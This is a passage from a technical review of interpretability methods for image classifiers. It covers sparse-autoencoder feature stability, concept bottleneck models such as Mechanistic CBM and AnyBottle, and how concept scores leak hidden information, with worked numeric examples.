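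In this SAE, a well-matched name was hardly a sign that changing the feature would produce the named thing. Features had an above-average match in 38.7% of cases and above-average steerability in 43.9%. If the two measures were unrelated, 17.0% of features would be above average on both, and the actual share was 18.8%. Another 36.3% were below average on both. These figures are weak evidence of how many names are correct, because some features would fall below average even if every name were good.

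The SAE also lacked many concepts that users might want. The names of its features included 96% of Broden's concepts, but only 73% and 55% of the concepts in two lists written for ImageNet, the dataset on which Kulkarni and colleagues had trained the SAE. Some of the missing concepts may be near-synonyms of names that were present, since each feature gets only one name.

### Features that change between runs

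Training starts from random numbers, so different runs can learn different features. Fel and colleagues measured this in 2025 by training each method four times on the same data and matching directions between runs to maximize their average cosine similarity. The average was 0.54 for the TopK SAE on DINOv2, compared with 0.93 for semi-NMF. In one case, the closest match in another run for the second most important "rabbit" feature had a similarity of 0.58. Someone who explained the same network twice could therefore give different reasons for the same answer.

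An average near 0.5 could mean that half the concepts stay and half are replaced, as they suggest, but it could also mean that every feature has a rough counterpart and none has an exact one.

The archetypal SAE ties each direction to the data. It first reduces the training activations to 32,000 cluster centers, then requires every direction to be a weighted average of these centers plus a small correction. This raised the similarity between runs to 0.93 while accounting for 89.3% of the variation, almost the same share as the ordinary TopK SAE.

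The improvement may partly come from how the runs are initialized. In the published pseudocode, each direction starts as one of the cluster centers, in a fixed order. Runs that share the same centers would therefore start from the same dictionary, whereas runs of ordinary SAEs start from different ones. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) cites another 2026 paper whose title attributes the stability to initialization and the design of the metric.

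In another test, which doesn't depend on comparing runs, Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether each kind of object had an SAE feature that revealed its presence. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE was right 95% of the time and the TopK SAE 81%. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the size of the set, so the TopK SAE had learned little about the separate objects.

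Features with similar directions can still have different effects on a model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* removes matched features from different training runs from DINOv2 and compares the effects on its output. The share of pairs with similar effects rises from layer 6 to layer 11, so features from later layers are more interchangeable between runs.

The number of features active at once can greatly affect how many of a sparse autoencoder's features are stable across training runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. It also predicts fairly well from a single run which features will be stable, which would save users from training several autoencoders. These percentages may not hold for image classifiers.

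An unstable feature may still be meaningful. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, find that stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and preserve a network's predictions, while each unstable one has little effect. Yet groups of unstable features often span the same small subspace of activation space in every run. Similarly, two maps can cover the same ground even if one has axes pointing north and east and the other northeast and northwest. The best-matching axes have a cosine similarity of only 0.71, so naming each axis separately would produce two different sets of names for the same plane.

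## Building a classifier on discovered concepts

Features found in a network's activations can also serve as the concepts in a new concept bottleneck model. This reverses the label-free approach, in which a language model proposes concepts that CLIP may not be able to detect. A feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is always detectable, because the autoencoder computes it from the network's activations, but it doesn't come with a name.

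### Naming directions in CLIP

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on CLIP's image activations for a large collection of captioned web pictures and used the feature scores directly as concept scores. To name a feature, they compared its direction with CLIP's vectors for the 20,000 most common English words and chose the word with the highest cosine similarity. For example, if the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the word "striped" at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.96 and "feather" at (0, 1) has 0.8, so the feature is named "striped". This naming method works only with networks such as CLIP, in which pictures and words share a space.

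The vocabulary doesn't depend on the task, so Rao and colleagues built it once and then trained a sparse linear classifier for each of four photo collections. Many of the features' names fit well. The feature "asleep", for example, responded to sleeping animals of different species. People who viewed the pictures that most activated each feature also found SAE features more consistent than CLIP's own units. Consistency was lower for features whose directions were further from their assigned words.

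The method gives every feature a word, even when no word on the list fits. De Santis, Tong and colleagues give two examples of how this can affect explanations in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. When a Discover-then-Name classifier mistook a great grey shrike for a scissor-tailed flycatcher, the concepts that contributed most were "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" and "flea". For a correctly classified melanoma, the top concept was "magnesium".

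### Labeling pictures instead of trusting the name

De Santis and colleagues treat a feature's name as a hypothesis about what the feature responds to. Their method, Mechanistic CBM, therefore doesn't use the features as concept scores. It uses them to choose a vocabulary and to find pictures worth labeling:

1. Train an SAE on the activations of a network that already performs the task, and drop the features that are almost never active.
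2. Show GPT-4.1, a multimodal model from OpenAI, ten pictures that strongly activate a feature, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten that don't. Half of the second group look similar to the first. Ask for a short description that doesn't name a class, and merge near-identical descriptions.
3. Ask GPT-4.1 whether each concept is present in up to 1,000 pictures, half of which activate the feature. It sees 25 at a time, next to the 25 pictures that activate the feature most.
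4. Train a concept predictor on these labels, then fit a sparse linear class predictor to its scores.

Most pictures have labels for only some concepts, so the training loss includes only those concepts. Suppose the predictor gives three concepts probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and the first is labeled present, the second is unlabeled, and the third is labeled absent. Leaving aside a correction for rare concepts, the loss is the average of −ln 0.8 for the first concept and −ln 0.9 for the third, or about 0.16.

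The finished classifier doesn't contain the SAE, so a concept name can be right for the classifier even if it is wrong for the original network. If GPT-4.1 called a grass feature "striped chest" but then labeled striped chests correctly, the concept predictor would learn to detect striped chests. Mechanistic CBM's explanations therefore describe its own predictions and can only suggest what the original network relies on.

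### Accuracy with about five concepts

De Santis and colleagues tested the method on CUB (bird photographs), ImageNet and ISIC 2018 (skin-lesion photographs in seven classes). The final vocabularies had 278 concepts for CUB, 2,648 for ImageNet and 73 for ISIC 2018.

A class predictor that uses more concepts is usually more accurate but harder to read. To compare methods fairly, De Santis and colleagues adjusted each one until five concepts, on average, made up at least 95% of the total contribution to a class score. The table gives the accuracy at that setting.

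| Classifier | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Mechanistic CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, modified | 69.1% | 64.6% | – |
| Label-free model | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| Discover-then-Name | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

The modified VLG-CBM searches every picture for every concept. The original searches only for concepts listed for the picture's true class, which reveals that class during training. Running the modified version on ImageNet would have taken about 300 days on one graphics processor.

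Mechanistic CBM was the most accurate readable model on all three datasets, but it was 3.0 percentage points less accurate than the original network on birds, 4.0 on ImageNet and 6.6 on skin lesions. Part of this gap comes from keeping the explanation short. When De Santis and colleagues averaged accuracy over six limits between 5 and 30 concepts, the gaps shrank to 2.5, 2.5 and 3.9 points.

The comparison with Discover-then-Name is less informative than the others. Discover-then-Name had to use CLIP, while Mechanistic CBM started from networks trained for each task, including one trained to recognize the 200 bird species. The label-free model and VLG-CBM started from the same networks as Mechanistic CBM, so their lower accuracy is better evidence that the choice and labeling of concepts matter.

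Gong and colleagues report even smaller gaps with another method. They select named concepts that together reconstruct CLIP's image vectors well. They then approximate each image's vector as a weighted sum of the vectors for a few concept phrases, discard the remainder, and classify the sum. Their model identified 84.8% of the CUB birds, compared with 84.5% for a linear classifier on the full CLIP vectors. It was slightly worse on skin lesions (81.4% against 83.2%) and on average over 11 datasets (87.0% against 87.4%). But these results don't show that five concepts would be enough, because Gong and colleagues limit how many concepts describe an image, not how many weights the class predictor uses. They also don't match the number of concepts across methods.

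### How good the labels are

De Santis and colleagues also checked how well the concept predictor had learned its concepts. On birds, it scored a picture with a concept higher than one without it 90.0% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the modified VLG-CBM, measured on its own concepts. On skin lesions, the figures were 80.6% and 73.4%.

Pictures "with the concept" are those that GPT-4.1 labeled as having it, so the results show that the concept predictor can reproduce GPT-4.1's labels, but not that the labels are correct. The choice of pictures also makes the test easier for common concepts. If a feature is active in many thousands of pictures, only those in the top 5% of its activations count as active examples, so the test excludes pictures that activate it weakly.

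To compare GPT-4.1's labels with people's, De Santis and colleagues had it label CUB's own attributes. It agreed with the human labels 69.5% of the time, or 65.9% without the reference pictures. Showing it one picture at a time raised agreement to 74.0%, but would have increased the cost of labeling ImageNet from about $370 to $9,250. Some of the disagreement is certainly due to errors in CUB's labels, so these figures don't measure how often GPT-4.1 was wrong.

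They then replaced GPT-4.1 with an open model, InternVL3.5, for both naming and labeling. Its names were more generic, so many of them merged and the ImageNet vocabulary shrank from 2,648 concepts to 1,768. ImageNet accuracy fell from 72.2% to 56.8%. The features were the same, so the whole drop came from the names and labels.

On birds, the swap reduced the measure of concept quality from 90.0% to 74.5%, but species accuracy only from 73.7% to 71.4%. If the classifier depended on recognizing the named properties, its accuracy should have fallen more. De Santis and colleagues suggest that the scores for birds may carry information about the species beyond the meaning of the concepts.

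The explanations often look sensible. For the great grey shrike, "black mask across eyes" contributed 4.6 of about 8.5 points, followed by the gray body and the white wing bars. The model misclassified one skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, after wrongly detecting "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero corrected the classification. Some minor concepts for moles described skin tone instead of the mole. De Santis and colleagues think the highlighting led GPT-4.1 to describe the surrounding skin.

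### Keeping only the concepts a task needs

Checking 2,648 names by hand is impractical, so *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) selects concepts before naming them. It starts with an SAE of 8,192 features on a CLIP-based image network, which is fine-tuned for the task. It also trains an ordinary two-layer classifier, the teacher, on the same network's activations. It then builds a list of concepts that lets a linear classifier, the student, match the teacher.

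The list grows by one concept per round. AnyBottle first fits the teacher's class scores for all the training pictures with a weighted sum of the concepts already on the list, plus a constant. The residual R is whatever this sum fails to reproduce. A candidate concept j, whose activations across the pictures form the list cⱼ, receives the score

sⱼ = ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖

and the candidate with the highest score joins the list. Dividing by the length of cⱼ prevents a concept from winning just because its activations are large.

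Suppose there are four photographs and one class, and the residuals are (3, 1, −2, −2). The teacher's score for the first photograph is then 3 points higher than the current concepts account for.

| Candidate | Activations | Dot product with residuals | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| White throat | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 7 | 2.24 | 3.13 |
| Feathers | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

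"White throat" is chosen because its activations best follow the pattern of the errors. "Feathers" is equally active in every photograph, so it can't account for differences in the teacher's scores.

After the first round, AnyBottle takes the pictures with the largest residuals, finds the regions that influence the teacher but not the student, and scores only the features active there. On a set of ten everyday classes, one round added a concept for small spheres, which improved recognition of golf balls. Averaged over six image datasets, the full procedure selected 145 concepts and ended 0.4 points below the teacher. When Stammer and colleagues had it choose concepts at random, it selected 231 and ended 2.1 points below.

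The table gives the results for each dataset. Accuracy is averaged over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Dataset | Concepts selected | Accuracy relative to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 everyday classes | 34 | +0.3 points |
| 10 dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 points |
| 15 machines | 110 | +0.3 points |
| 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 points |
| 102 flowers | 166 | +1.1 points |
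| 7 kinds of skin lesion | 447 | −2.2 points |

These gaps are smaller than those of Mechanistic CBM, but the standard is lower because Stammer and colleagues compare AnyBottle with a small classifier on fixed activations rather than a whole network trained for the task. They describe the teacher for skin lesions as weak, yet AnyBottle needed 447 concepts to come close to it. When the SAE was not fine-tuned on skin pictures, AnyBottle fell 12.4 points short. A general pool of features may therefore lack what a specialized task needs. Discover-then-Name came closer to its own teacher on lesions, but used about ten times as many concepts.

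### Fewer concepts for easy pictures

AnyBottle can also classify a picture without using its whole list of concepts. In the final round of training, Stammer and colleagues repeatedly pick a random point in the list and set every later concept to zero. This technique, called nested dropout, trains the class predictor to work with any number of concepts from the top of the list. For a new picture, the classifier adds concepts in order until its confidence in one class is high enough.

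Confidence passed 90% with two active concepts for a picture of a gorilla and with three for a boxer dog, while a picture of a polar bear needed 14 to reach 95%. On three of the six datasets, the first 27 concepts or fewer were enough to reach 90% of the classifier's full accuracy.

This shortens many explanations, but the number of concepts doesn't depend only on how difficult a picture is, because the list has the same order for every picture. If the concept that identifies polar bears was added late, the classifier would have to go through all the earlier concepts first, even for a very clear photograph of a polar bear.

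A short list of concepts can also be named more carefully. Stammer and colleagues use an automated agent that tests a possible name by generating or editing pictures, for example changing an object's color to see whether a feature responds to color or shape. The agent still makes mistakes. It named one concept "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", although several of the pictures that activated it seem to show the handle of a chainsaw. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the names, which is realistic for a few dozen concepts but less so for the 447 on skin lesions.

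### Tracing a concept through the network

In all of these classifiers, a reader can follow the calculation from concept scores to class but not from pixels to concept scores. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, make both parts traceable by changing the network's layers. They use B-cos layers, in which a unit with the weight vector w, scaled to length 1, turns the input x into

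(w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B−1)

Here cos(x, w) is the cosine similarity of the input and the weights, and B is a fixed number greater than 1. For any particular input, the second factor is a single number, so the unit's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights that depend on the picture. Combining the layers gives another weighted sum, and because the layers have no added constants, the parts add up exactly to the output.

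FaCT places an SAE between two of these layers and passes on only the reconstructed activations. The class score is then exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's activation is exactly the sum of the pixels' contributions. In one picture of a school bus, an early-layer concept for yellow contributes 4.3% of the class score. All classes share one set of concepts, so a later-layer concept for wheels contributes to several classes.

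Even when concept contributions add up exactly to the output, they don't show how the output would change if a concept were removed. Suppose a single unit with B = 2 and weights (0.6, 0.8) takes two concept scores, 3 for "yellow" and 4 for "wheel". The input points in the same direction as the weights, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, of which "wheel" contributes 3.2. If we set the "wheel" score to 0, the cosine falls to 0.6 and the output becomes 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08. The output drops by 3.92 rather than 3.2 because removing "wheel" also lowers the effective weight on "yellow", from 0.6 to 0.36. Users therefore have to rerun the network to find the effect of correcting a concept score.

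Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that FaCT's concept contributions measure importance better than earlier approximate methods do, and they describe its accuracy on ImageNet as competitive. The main drawback is that the network needs B-cos layers, so this kind of tracing doesn't work on an ordinary network already in use.

### Adding concepts that discovery missed

Discovery may not find the concepts a user cares about. Kulkarni and colleagues found that their SAE lacked many concepts from lists written for the same dataset they had trained it on. Their concept bottleneck SAE combines discovered features with concepts the user chooses. They rank the 65,536 discovered features by how well each matches its name and how reliably changing it produces the named concept, and keep the best 30,000. They then add a new feature for each concept on the user's list that the remaining features lack.

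The combined model rebuilds an activation v as

v̂ = D′z′ + b + D_c σ(c)

where z′ holds the scores of the kept features, c holds the scores of the added concepts, σ keeps only the five largest of these, and D′ and D_c contain the directions. The offset b is the same as before. Training pushes the added scores to follow CLIP's scores for the concept phrases, so no one has to label pictures. The added concepts therefore depend on CLIP's ability to detect them, as in the label-free model.

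Kulkarni and colleagues report that interpretability improved by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%, on average across three systems that generate text or images. The interpretability figure combines name matching with a measure of whether each feature responds to a single kind of thing. In the one system for which they give a breakdown, nearly all of the gain in name matching came from deleting features. The average name-match score rose from 0.154 for the original SAE to 0.238 for the kept features alone, then to 0.244 after they added the chosen concepts. The additions matter more for coverage and for restoring information that the deletions removed. Kulkarni and colleagues didn't use the model as a classifier, so its effect on classification accuracy is unknown.

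### Inherited shortcuts

Concepts taken from a trained classifier are relevant to the task in the sense that they helped that classifier perform it. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that if the teacher classifier relies on a shortcut, AnyBottle will select concepts that reproduce it.

One of AnyBottle's text tests shows how much a poor teacher can matter. The task was to say whether a sentence from a medical abstract described the background, objective, methods, results or conclusion. The teacher, a small language model prompted without further training, was right only about 28% of the time. AnyBottle selected 23 concepts on average and reached 43.8%, which was higher than the teacher because its final class predictor learned from the true labels. A linear classifier on all of the active features reached 70.9%, so the features contained much useful information that AnyBottle missed with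 this teacher.

Discovery can also reveal a shortcut. If a bird classifier recognizes gulls by the sea behind them, a concept such as "open water" may appear in the explanation with a large weight, and a user can remove it. The filter Gong and colleagues use against background concepts would hide this shortcut.

A shortcut can remain even after its concept is removed or filtered out. Mechanistic CBM computes all its concept scores from the original network's activations, which would still contain information about the water. If most of the training pictures with webbed feet also showed water, the "webbed feet" detector could respond partly to water, and deleting "open water" would not change that. De Santis and colleagues concede that there is still no systematic way to tell whether a concept predictor has learned a concept as intended or through such a correlation. FaCT's pixel contributions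 could reveal the problem in an individual photograph if they showed that the "webbed feet" score came mostly from pixels in the sea.

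## When concept scores carry hidden information

Leakage can make even a correct concept score misleading, because the exact number may contain information that the concept's name doesn't cover.

Suppose a concept bottleneck model has to tell Savannah sparrows from white-throated sparrows. Both have white throats, and the model always detects them, with a score of about 0.91 for Savannah sparrows and 0.97 for white-throated sparrows. An explanation that says "white throat: present" is true of every bird and seems useless for separating the species. But the class predictor receives the numbers. If it computes

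100 × (score − 0.94)

and answers "white-throated sparrow" when the result is positive, it gets −3 for one species and 3 for the other, and is always right. A user who confirms a Savannah sparrow's white throat by setting the score to 1 raises the result to 6. A true statement about the bird has then turned a right answer into a wrong one.

A reader can't tell from the scores whether a difference between 0.91 and 0.97 is leakage. If white-throated sparrows really have whiter throats, the score may just measure the concept more finely than a yes-or-no label does.

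Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) give a medical example in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. A model recommends cancer treatments from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the concepts covers this, so training may cause the grade score to encode signs of spread as well. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change that hidden information too.

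### Where the extra information comes from

Joint training most clearly encourages leakage, because it adjusts the concept scores to reduce class errors. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, measured this on the knee X-rays used by Koh and colleagues. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts in the bottleneck and compared them with a class predictor that received the concept's true label. With true labels, the typical error in the arthritis grade was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, although they had only a prediction of the same concept. With all ten concepts, the joint error was 0.42, so almost any single score carried nearly as much information about the grade as all ten together.

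Margeloiu and colleagues found that sequential models, which learn the concepts before the class, did about as well as the true labels, and concluded that sequential training does not encourage leakage. Their figures suggest that a little information still leaks, because the sequential models had a lower error than the true labels for nine of the ten concepts and the same error for the tenth.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed that leakage can be large even without joint training. Their task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were absent from every picture and the true concept labels could not help predict the class. They then trained a concept predictor without using the class labels.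 A class predictor trained on its scores was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This works because a continuous score depends on how far an input lies from the concept's decision boundary, so it preserves part of the layout of the data. The scores for "four" had a −0.72 correlation with position along the direction in which the pictures vary most, and that position alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. The amount of leakage also depends on design choices unrelated to the concepts, such as whether the scores are bounded. On a small synthetic dataset, true concept labels gave a class accuracy of 74.5%, compared with 95.9% for scores that could take any value and 89.5% for scores restricted to between 0 and 1.

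Concept scores can carry more hidden information when the vocabulary is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no properties and trained models to predict whether at least two were present, but named only two of the properties as concepts. The true labels of those two allow at most 75% accuracy, because they determine the answer when they agree, which is half the time, and otherwise leave a 50% chance of guessing correctly. (The paper's appendix gives a maximum of about 83%, which is too high.) Jointly trained bottlenecks with just these two concepts exceeded 90%. Each of the two scores also ranked inputs with the unnamed property above inputs without it about 75% of the time, although the property was unrelated to either concept.

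### Binary against continuous scores

Two surveys differ on whether binary or continuous concept scores leak more information. Sinha and Zhang write that binary scores leak significantly more, and credit the finding to Mahinpei and colleagues. Knab and colleagues instead describe binary scores as a response to the problems of continuous ones.

The original experiment supports Knab and colleagues. Mahinpei and colleagues used pictures of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and created meaningless concepts by cutting the space of pixel values with random planes. A picture "has" such a concept if it falls on one side of the plane. They then predicted whether each digit was odd or even, using either the binary concepts or a concept predictor's continuous scores.

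| Random concepts | Accuracy from binary values | Accuracy from continuous scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Continuous scores always did better, and their lead grew with the number of concepts. The survey by Sinha and Zhang mistakenly reports the opposite result.

Binary values can also carry information about the class, since 100 meaningless ones still gave 78.3% accuracy. Whether that counts as leakage depends on the definition. Most properties of a picture, even arbitrary ones, are statistically related to the class, so a binary value for one reveals something about it. In the stricter sense, leakage is only the information a score adds beyond the concept's true label.

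### Bottlenecks of random words

The same effect appears in vocabularies made of words. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, by De Santis and colleagues, cites a 2023 report by Yan and colleagues that random words can match the accuracy of concepts written by people or language models. This requires at least roughly half as many words as there are entries in the network's activation.

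When the two numbers are equal, the class predictor can simply rebuild the original classifier, as it can in a post-hoc bottleneck. Suppose an activation has two entries, a and b, and an ordinary classifier computes 2a − b. A bottleneck has two absurd concepts, "teapot", with the score a + b, and "Tuesday", with the score a − b. A class predictor with the weights 0.5 and 1.5 computes

0.5(a + b) + 1.5(a − b) = 2a − b

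which is the original classifier exactly. The explanation would list teapots and Tuesdays as reasons for naming a sparrow, and the accuracy would be no lower than before.

The way people or programs label concepts can leak the class even when a model uses very few words per decision. De Santis and colleagues tested this on CUB with VLG-CBM, which looks for a concept only in pictures of the classes that concept was written for. With random words instead of concepts, the model came close to the ordinary network's accuracy while using one or two words per decision. A word marked as present only in pictures of one species is practically another name for that species. When they searched every picture for every concept, accuracy dropped a lot with both random words and real concepts.

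The Mechanistic CBM was more accurate with real concepts than with random words when three to five concepts explained a decision. With ten or more, most of this advantage disappeared, so accuracy with long explanations is almost no evidence that the concepts matter.

### Where concept predictors look

Margeloiu and colleagues also drew saliency maps for individual concepts to see which pixels influenced a score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of three saliency methods highlighted the leg for "leg color". *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) repeated the analysis with another method and found that the bird's eye often influenced concepts unrelated to eyes. For a Le Conte's sparrow, the model could score "bill shorter than head" without input from the bill.

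These maps are suggestive at best, because there are general doubts about saliency methods and Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspect that existing methods are poorly suited to concept scores. The experiment by Raman and colleagues, in which models scored concepts that were completely covered, is more convincing because it altered the input images.

CUB's species-level labels are a likelier cause than joint training, which isn't the main cause because independently trained models had the same maps. A concept predictor can predict a bird's "leg color" label well by recognizing the species from any part of the bird, even if grass hides the legs, so training rewards it for relying on the wrong part of the image.

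### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues define two scores that compare a model's concept scores with the true labels. They use entropy, H, which measures how uncertain a quantity is (one bit for a fair coin), and mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. The concepts-task leakage of concept i is

CTLᵢ = max( 0, [ I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y) ] / H(y) )

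where ĉᵢ is the predicted score, cᵢ the true label and y the class. In the example with the two white throats, the label is the same for both species and reveals nothing about them, so I(cᵢ, y) is 0. The score reveals the species completely. If the species are equally common, I(ĉᵢ, y) and H(y) are both one bit and the leakage is 1, the maximum.

Interconcept leakage applies the same idea to pairs of concepts:

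ICLᵢⱼ = max( 0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)) )

Suppose white throats and striped chests occur independently, each in half the birds. The "striped chest" score takes two values, but the "white throat" score takes four, one for each combination of the two concepts. The scores have entropies of one and two bits and share one bit, so the leakage is 1/√2, or about 0.71. A model's overall leakage scores are averages over its concepts.

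Standard accuracy measures can miss leakage entirely. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-drawn shapes, and both predicted concepts and classes with accuracy that rounded to 100%. When they replaced every concept score with its true label, one model stayed as accurate as a class predictor trained on true labels, while the other fell 67 percentage points below that predictor. The leakage scores clearly separated the two models.

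Across eight versions of five datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 for skin lesions to 0.84, and was 0.72 for CUB. The correlation for ICL was usually lower. The Oracle Impurity Score, an older measure that trains extra networks to predict each concept from the scores of the others, had a correlation of −0.06 on skin lesions. Parisini and colleagues call their scores strongly predictive, which is fair for the shapes, but on skin lesions CTL accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in this loss between models.

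CTL examines one concept at a time, so it would be zero for two concept scores that reveal the class only in combination. Both leakage measures also need true concept labels, which label-free models don't have. Under Parisini and colleagues' formula, a binary concept score can leak through its mistakes, although they treat independently trained models with binary scores as free of leakage by definition and measured values close to zero. For example, two species might be equally common, with a crest on half the birds of each. If the model is right about every bird of one species but predicts a crest for every bird of the other, the crest score has a CTL of 0.31. Independent training prevents the class predictor from learning to exploit such mistakes, but the concept model can still make them.

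Parisini and colleagues used the scores to examine concept embedding models, which pass a whole vector per concept to the class predictor. They found that these models' accuracy comes mainly from information beyond the concepts. Some of this information concerns the class, as the design intends, and some concerns other concepts. They also identified "alignment leakage", a further kind of class information that arises because training includes corrections. A model that leaks more may improve more when someone corrects it, so a good response to corrections is no longer reassuring for these models.

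### Counting the concepts behind a decision

When there are no concept labels, researchers measure how many concepts a model uses. The number of effective concepts (NEC), which Srivastava, Yan and Weng introduced with VLG-CBM, is the average number of nonzero weights per class in the class predictor. They showed that an untrained, random concept layer can recover an ordinary network's accuracy if the predictor can use every concept, and that this ability shrinks as the number of nonzero weights falls.

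A limit on NEC also limits the vocabulary. With three classes and a limit of five, the whole model can use at most 15 concepts. De Santis and colleagues consider this too strict for varied classes such as ImageNet's pineapples, which may be peeled or growing in a field. Their alternative, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), counts concepts per decision. The contribution of concept k to a class is u = |score × weight|. Sorted from largest to smallest, the contributions give

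NCC = average of min{ κ : u₍₁₎ + … + u₍κ₎ ≥ τ · (total of all u) }

over all images and classes, with τ usually set to 0.95. If six concepts contribute 5, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.3 and 0.2 to a class, the total is 10 and the four largest add up to 9.5. NCC counts four concepts here, and NEC counts six.

Both numbers measure an explanation's length better than they measure leakage. The model that separates two sparrows by their scores of 0.91 and 0.97 uses a single concept, and all the information that separates them is leaked. VLG-CBM with random words as concepts did nearly as well as the ordinary network at an NCC of about 1.5. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that capping NCC doesn't eliminate leakage, because models with random words still do much better than chance under a cap.

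### Right class, wrong concepts

Some papers describe leakage as a kind of shortcut learning, but a model can also predict the right class without leakage by using concepts with unintended meanings. This is called a reasoning shortcut.

Suppose a bird belongs to species A if it has both a striped chest and a white throat, or neither, and to species B if it has exactly one of them. A model trained only on species labels learns both concepts backwards, scoring each as present when it is absent and absent when it is present. It still always predicts the right species, because reversing both scores doesn't change whether they match. The scores are binary and contain no more information about the species than the true concept labels would, so CTL is zero.

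Correcting a concept exposes the problem. For a bird of species B with stripes and a dark throat, the model predicts no stripes and a white throat. If a user corrects only the stripes, the concepts become stripes and a white throat, and the model predicts species A.

Leakage and reasoning shortcuts therefore need different checks. Comparing the scores with true concept labels on even a few pictures would reveal reversed concepts, but it would not reveal leakage in the scores for two white throats that the model detects correctly. Training with concept labels prevents the reversal because reversed scores would contradict the labels, but joint training with those labels can still produce leakage.

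### What the remedies cost

Binary scores remove the difference between 0.91 and 0.97, but they also remove the difference between 0.51 and 0.97, so the class predictor can't give a doubtful detection less weight and a user can't see which scores to check. Mahinpei and colleagues add that continuous scores are useful for diagnosis. If they predict the class much better than the true concept labels do, the concept vocabulary is probably incomplete.

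Parisini and colleagues found that leakage in joint training fell as the concept weight λ rose, but never reached zero. When λ exceeded about 10, models often learned the class poorly or began to leak more again. Independent training is safer because the class predictor learns only from true concept labels, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that it may be the only scheme that works as intended. How much accuracy it loses depends on the concept vocabulary. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports that an independent model with 22 of CUB's 112 attributes identified only 47.6% of the birds.

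Removing correlations between concept scores can leave hidden information in them. Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening, a method that removes these correlations during training, and could still predict each concept from the parts of the representation assigned to others. Uncorrelated quantities can still be closely related. For example, if x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, its correlation with x² is zero, although x determines x².

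A side channel, such as a residual path, is meant to carry the missing information so that the concept scores don't have to. Sinha and Zhang describe a version by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) that computes the class from both the concepts and the image. Part of the decision then depends on information that has no named concept, and the side channel may not keep that information separate from the named concepts. When Mahinpei and colleagues added an extra number to the bottleneck for their unnamed third property, it didn't consistently encode that property, and in some runs it contained information about the two named ones.

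Limiting the number of concepts per decision also lowers accuracy. On bird images, the label-free model's accuracy averaged 71.1% across six limits between 5 and 30 concepts, 13 points higher than its accuracy with five concepts.

### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real concept vocabularies are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. He calls leakage benign if it supplies information the concepts lack and stays separate from the part of the representation that changes when someone corrects a concept.

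To encourage this, he adds a penalty, like the one Marcou and colleagues use, for wrong class predictions made when all the concepts have their true values. He tested it on a hybrid model with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed numbers. The hybrid identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for the independent model, and the two detected the named concepts about equally well. The hybrid also responded well to corrections, whereas large hybrids trained without the penalty hardly responded at all. Of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species, the hybrid and the independent model shared 4.3 on average. Two independent models from different training runs shared 4.5, and a hybrid without the penalty shared only 2.0 with the independent model.

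The experiment refutes the claim that leakage always ruins corrections, but it is less convincing on readability. Even if the five largest weights belong to named concepts, hundreds of smaller weights on unnamed numbers may together count for more, and the comparison doesn't measure their total contribution. The gain of 26 percentage points must come from information that the 22 concepts don't provide, and a user looking at the scores for one photograph can't tell whether that information determined the answer.

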